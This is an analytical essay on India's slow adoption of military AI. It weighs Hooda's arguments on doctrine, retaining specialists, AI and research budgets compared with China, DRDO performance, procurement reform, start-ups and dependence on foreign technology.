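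Hooda goes too far when he writes that technology without doctrine is "of little use". The Indian army says AI helped it in Operation Sindoor, when there was no published joint doctrine on AI. Ukraine improvised with commercial drones before it built units around them. Both armies learned what the technology was good for by using it, and a doctrine written beforehand would have been largely guesswork. HQ IDS therefore had a reason to wait in 2020, but that reason is much weaker now that Indian commanders have used AI in a real conflict and can say what worked.

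### Keeping and finding people

Officers usually move to a new post after a short time, and Hooda wanted those working on AI to stay much longer. In the Ladakh example, the officer who remembers why the alarms on one route stopped may have left by the time anyone attacks along it. But armies promote people largely for commanding units, so an officer who spends eight years on software may fall behind his peers. Hooda proposed incentives for outside experts but none for soldiers who stay in AI work. The 2020 primer came closer to addressing this problem by suggesting a study of whether the forces need a separate AI cadre, which could have its own path to promotion.

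Hooda also wanted to recruit from private industry, with suitable incentives and security clearances, and to run training programmes that keep pace with the industry. HQ IDS had suggested hiring skilled people on contract and bringing in civilians from ministries and state-owned companies. Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt May Expand Territorial Army Role To Include AI Experts* reports that officials are considering direct entry and honorary ranks for specialists in AI, cybersecurity and information warfare. The Territorial Army is a part-time volunteer force, so it could attract engineers who would not leave their companies for a military career. It would help less with systems that the same people must look after every day.

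Much of the publicly known training is short. The Tri-Services Future Warfare Course, which covers far more than AI, lasts four weeks. SP's MAI (2026) reports that its fourth edition ended on 30 August 2026. In November, the Military Institute of Technology in Pune held a seminar called "AI vs AI" as part of a three-day technology programme, according to IANS's *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh stresses AI-linked operational preparedness* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the Sarvam agreement covers training, among other areas.

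Courses like these can teach an officer what AI does and where it tends to fail. According to the primer, personnel at every level would need this basic literacy. But the courses are too short to teach an officer to retrain a surveillance model or notice that an adversary has been feeding it false training data. For those skills, the primer recommended long courses leading to diplomas and degrees. An officer who takes one will then need a posting that uses the training.

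## Money, procurement and the slow pace of adoption

In May 2023 Hooda said that India adopts military technology more slowly than China mainly because it spends too little on research and its defence industry cannot yet develop and build highly sophisticated weapons. Elsewhere he blamed slow procurement, and he wanted the DRDO to concentrate on fewer things.

Research spending and procurement don't affect AI adoption equally. According to Hooda's AI brief, the technology was already available, so a lack of Indian research can't be the main reason a brigade has no software for translating intercepted messages. Research spending matters more for whether India can build such software itself or must depend on other countries. Procurement affects how soon the brigade gets it, whoever builds it.

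### The AI budget

Hooda reported that the ministry would give DAIPA Rs 100 crore (1 billion rupees, or about $12 million in early 2023) a year for five years to pay for AI projects, infrastructure, data preparation and building skills. The army, navy and air force would each set aside another Rs 100 crore a year to develop applications. The total would be Rs 400 crore, or about $50 million, a year.

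Hooda called this a good first step but "clearly inadequate". He compared it with a 2021 estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the Chinese military spent $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year on AI research and procurement. That is 32 to 54 times the Indian figure.

According to Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*, the government's 2018 task force recommended spending Rs 1,000 crore a year for five years. The ministry and the services together set aside 40 per cent of that. Even if they had set aside the full amount, China would have spent 13 to 22 times as much.

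These ratios are rough. The Indian figure is money set aside rather than spent, and the Chinese figure is an outside estimate. An Indian air defence programme may also include AI that isn't counted in the Rs 400 crore. $50 million buys a lot of programmers' time in India, but imported processors cost India as much as they cost anyone else. Even if India's money bought twice as much as China's, the gap would still be 16 to 27 times.

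The equal split between the services doesn't seem to be based on need. It comes to about Rs 870 for each soldier and nearly Rs 13,000 for each sailor, based on personnel figures from parliamentary records cited in Ali's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (2026). Headcount is a crude measure of need, but the army also has the desert and mountain posts that need separate training data.

The ministry does not appear to have published how much of the AI money it and the services have spent. If the five years began when the ministry created DAIPA in 2019, the commitment has expired. Ali's analysis of the 2026–27 defence budget includes no separate figure for AI.

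India's civilian AI programme has been slow to spend its allocation. By December 2025, three-quarters of the way through the financial year, the electronics ministry had spent Rs 256 crore on the IndiaAI Mission. *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays* puts that at 32 per cent of the revised allocation, and reports delays in buying 10,000 graphics processors. If the armed forces had similar trouble, a bigger AI budget alone would not have sped up adoption.

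### Research spending and the DRDO

In 2023 Hooda wrote that India spent 4 per cent of its defence budget, or about $3 billion, on research. He put China's share at about 20 per cent, or $45 billion, but noted that nobody outside China knew the exact figure. Across the whole economy, he wrote, India spent 0.7 per cent of GDP on research ($65 billion) and China 2.1 per cent ($551 billion). These dollar totals are probably adjusted for local prices, because 0.7 per cent of India's GDP in 2022 was only about $24 billion at market exchange rates.

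Setting Hooda's figures beside Ali's figures for total military spending gives the best evidence for his complaint:

| Annual spending | China | India | China as a multiple of India |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defence (2024) | $314 billion | $86 billion | 3.6 |
| Defence research (Hooda, 2023) | about $45 billion | about $3 billion | 15 |
| Military AI (Chinese estimate from 2021) | $1.6–2.7 billion | about $50 million | 32–54 |

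The rows come from different years and the Chinese research and AI figures are uncertain, but the gap widens too sharply for China's larger budget to explain all of it. India also spends a smaller share of its budget on new technology. Salaries and pensions will take 44 per cent of its defence spending in 2026–27.

Ali calculates that research fell from 4.7 per cent of defence spending in 2014–15 to 3.7 per cent in the 2026–27 budget. The 2026–27 allocation is roughly Rs 29,000 crore ($3.2 billion at early 2026 exchange rates), barely more than Hooda's figure from three years before. The ministry has asked for the share to rise to about 10 per cent over the next decade.

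Hooda also thought the DRDO spent its money badly. In 2023 it had 52 laboratories and about 25,000 staff, and almost half its budget went on running costs. He wanted it to outsource simple research, become leaner and focus on specific advanced technologies. Running costs include scientists' pay, so a high share is not necessarily waste. The DRDO's delivery record is stronger evidence of a problem. Ali reports that government auditors reviewed 178 of its projects in 2022 and found that 119 had missed their original deadlines. In 49 cases the delay was longer than the project's original schedule. The DRDO had also declared some projects successful although they fell short of key objectives.

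The DRDO has partly done what Hooda wanted. It has left 183 systems for industry to develop and says it will concentrate on major weapons, platforms and sensors. The Week's *Defence ministry spends over Rs 29,500 crore on DRDO projects* (2025) reports that the DRDO has set up 15 joint centres with universities and industry. It also lets companies use its technology without a fee or royalty when they supply the Indian forces. But it still starts many projects. According to TaxTMI, a minister told parliament that the DRDO had approved 148 in three years, nearly one a week.

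Since 2022 the government has also reserved a quarter of the defence research budget for industry, start-ups and universities. The budget did not grow to match, so the DRDO ran short of money for its own projects. The government then took about Rs 2,000 crore from the DRDO's budget for new "deep-tech" schemes. Hooda wanted to free money for advanced research by cutting simpler work, but the DRDO has had to share its money with no obvious fall in the number of projects it takes on.

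### Buying software under rules for weapons

A major purchase begins with an "Acceptance of Necessity", which is approval in principle. The defence ministry then asks companies for information and proposals, runs trials, negotiates a price and places an order. In September 2024 Hooda wrote that the first delivery often came three to eight years after approval, and the rest took another three to five. The ministry gave a lower figure of 19 to 26 months that year, perhaps because it was not counting the wait for delivery. Parliament's defence committee thought even that was too long, since the technology could become obsolete in the meantime.

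A howitzer that takes six years to arrive is still useful, but a language model chosen in late 2020 and delivered in late 2026 would be outdated, since it would be two years older than ChatGPT. Software also changes after delivery. If engineers retrain a surveillance model on new footage, the army is no longer using the version it tested, and a contract that fixes every specification at the start may not pay for the new version.

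This is why Hooda wanted a separate procurement policy for AI. His 2023 brief does not say what the policy should contain, but in 2024 he suggested copying the American "Other Transaction Authority", which lets agencies sign agreements outside the usual procurement rules. He credited it with getting the MRAP, a mine-resistant vehicle, from development into production in 90 days instead of the usual 18 to 24 months. But the MRAP was an urgent priority in two wars, so the contract type was probably not the only reason for the speed.

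In February 2026 the defence ministry released a draft Defence Acquisition Procedure to replace the 2020 rules. News On AIR's *DAP 2026 has been designed to bolster self-reliance* (2026) reports that faster acquisition was one of its aims. Several changes listed by Aviation Space India match Hooda's complaints:

- a new route for buying cheap, fast-moving technology;
- more decisions at lower levels when the technology is new or quick to develop;
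- compensation for every company that passes the trials;
- for start-up projects, development in successive versions and five years of assured orders.

Pant and K, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, welcome the draft procurement rules for bringing start-ups into mainstream procurement. The rules are general and are not the AI policy Hooda asked for, but they provide for buying in successive versions, which is the change most needed for AI.

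In a second reform, in June 2026, Rajnath Singh gave the forces wider authority over running-cost purchases worth more than Rs 125,000 crore a year and doubled the spending limits for research and for replacing imports, according to ANI's *Rajnath Singh Releases DFPDS-2026 for Rs 1.25 Lakh Crore Defence Boost* (2026). Business Standard's *Beyond financial powers* (2026) explains that the aim is to move decisions closer to officers in the field. This wider authority could do more for AI than a large weapons budget, since labelling data and maintaining software are continuing costs.

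Deliveries can still be late when purchases are approved faster. In July 2020, during the border crisis with China, the ministry waived some of the usual rules so that the army could make emergency purchases. Auditors later found that suppliers had missed the delivery deadline in 72 per cent of the contracts they examined.

### Start-ups and the Russian comparison

Hooda argues in a September 2024 brief that private companies now lead in AI and other technologies that armies need, and that India should draw on its start-ups because it has no equivalent of Microsoft or Google. The defence ministry already had a programme for this, Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), which offered grants of up to Rs 1.5 crore, and up to Rs 10 crore or Rs 25 crore for some larger projects.

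The orders that followed were small. In six years iDEX led to the purchase of 35 items worth Rs 2,000 crore, just over 1 per cent of India's defence capital spending in 2024–25 alone. State-owned companies still accounted for almost 80 per cent of defence production. Two of them, Hindustan Aeronautics (HAL) and Bharat Electronics, were founding members of the company that runs iDEX, although they sometimes compete with the firms it supports.

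Hooda described a "valley of death" between a successful demonstration and a military order. A start-up gets most of its funding early, then has to pay its staff for years without knowing whether anyone will buy the product. He had several remedies:

- staff iDEX with full-time military personnel, technologists and business executives, and have it look for useful commercial products;
- gradually reduce the role of the two state-owned companies;
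- list every defence innovation programme on one website, so that agencies don't duplicate work and companies can see what the forces need;
- set up a defence venture capital fund run by professional managers, on the model of In-Q-Tel, which the CIA funds.

A venture fund would help a start-up survive the wait for an order but would not shorten it. By Hooda's own account the shortage is of orders, so the five years of assured orders in the draft rules would probably help more. The Indian Air Force has shown that buying from start-ups can work, through its Mehar Baba drone competition, which led to a Rs 300 crore order for a swarm system from an Indian start-up.

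Hooda concluded from the war in Ukraine that a system led by the private sector works better than one led by the state, and that India's state-led system would suffer as Russia's had. Ukraine had gone from seven drone manufacturers to about 200, whereas Russia made poorer use of its companies because it bought centrally, preferred military-grade equipment and gave start-ups little support.

Hooda's own figures make the lesson less clear. He notes that Russia had gone from making no military quadcopters to making 100,000 a month. Ukraine's target of a million drones in 2024 is about 83,000 a month. The two figures may not cover the same types of drone, but Russia had clearly learned to produce them in bulk. Ranjan (2024), a retired Indian infantry colonel, drew nearly the opposite lesson that April in *Marching ahead with technology absorption*. He attributed Russia's advantage at the time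 partly to traditional defence lines and a stronger military industry.

China is a bigger problem for the argument. Hooda says it adopts technology faster than India, and he describes its national strategy of Military-Civil Fusion, in which the state draws civilian research and companies into military work. State direction therefore cannot be what holds India back. His narrower point is sounder. Small companies need a buyer who decides quickly, and a government can be that buyer.

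### Dependence on foreign technology

Hooda warned in 2023 that exporting countries rarely share their most advanced technology, and that India relied on foreign hardware and software even in IT, where it had expertise. This reliance also carries a political risk, because India could not count on help from American technology companies in a war that Washington saw differently from the one in Ukraine. Hooda thought these companies backed Ukraine because they had to follow Washington's policy. Tarapore (2026), in *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*, judges that the recent rupture between India and the United States has probably done permanent damage to political trust.

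Self-reliance can mean accepting less capable weapons, though. Tarapore recalls that General Bipin Rawat, then Chief of Defence Staff, was ready to accept Indian weapons that met only 70 per cent of the military's requirements while local industry improved. This compromise may suit software better than rifles, because engineers can update software after delivery, but it would be a bad one for a system that picks targets. Tarapore writes that India still relied heavily on foreign aircraft, cruise missiles and air defences in Operation Sindoor.

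The draft procurement rules are meant to reduce this dependence through ownership requirements. Pant and K explain that a product counts as Indian-designed only if an Indian company owns its design documents and source code and has the sole right to upgrade it. JSA (2026), a law firm, says the draft is also intended to secure permanent access to critical intellectual property.

To retrain an AI model, the army needs the model's parameters and suitable data, and the right to use both, as well as the source code. Strict ownership rules could put off the commercial companies Hooda wants to attract, since a firm that sells image recognition to factories won't want to give up its main product. He recommended agreements that set out who owns the technology, who may use it and how the parties share the revenue.

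The agreement between HQ IDS and Sarvam is an attempt at an Indian alternative. It runs for five years, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026), and IANS reports that Sarvam will provide continuing technical support as well as applications. Continuing support suits software better than a single delivery. Running the models on Indian infrastructure keeps military data in the country, but the most powerful AI processors still come from foreign companies.

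### Whether adoption has sped up

The army declared 2024 its "Year of Technology Absorption", which covered AI, drones, robotics, sensors and other technologies. Ranjan thought the military was moving in the right direction, but said absorption had to be visible in units as well as at headquarters. Like Hooda, he wanted a procurement policy suited to new technology. The army's use of AI in Operation Sindoor in May 2025 is the best public evidence of progress, though that evidence comes from the army itself.

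The ministry has been approving more purchases. In July 2026 it cleared proposals worth about Rs 52,000 crore, including counter-drone systems (Rana, *First DAC under new military leadership clears Rs 52,000 crore buys*, 2026). It cleared another Rs 110,000 crore in September (The Pioneer, *Defence ministry clears Rs 1.1 lakh crore hardware buys*, 2026) and Rs 212,000 crore in October (Webindia123, *DAC clears capital acquisition proposals worth Rs 2.12 lakh crore*, 2026). Together these approvals come to 1.6 times the year's defence capital budget.

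But these are approvals in principle, and Hooda's three to eight years start from that point. The September list was mostly traditional equipment such as helicopters, radars, bridges and mine layers. The most encouraging part for Hooda is that Indian industry is to supply about 98 per cent of the purchases. In November, Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026) still argued that India had the money to modernise its forces but was short of time.

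Tarapore is more pessimistic, finding that major reorganisation and purchases remained stalled even though Rajnath Singh had declared 2025 the "year of reforms". The air force was down to 29 of its 42 authorised fighter squadrons, and its chief complained that he could not think of one project that had finished on time.

Delays in fighter jet deliveries, however, are poor evidence about AI adoption. India cannot yet make the engines these jets need, whereas the army trained its own electronic intelligence model on data it already had. Hooda's account of a weak industry and long procurement fits aircraft better than software that soldiers can build or adapt themselves. The shortage of usable data may delay AI more than the shortage of factories.

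Hooda is probably right that China adopts military technology faster than India, but budgets cannot show how much faster. A better test would be how long Chinese and Indian brigades take to get a new AI tool into regular use, but neither army publishes that.
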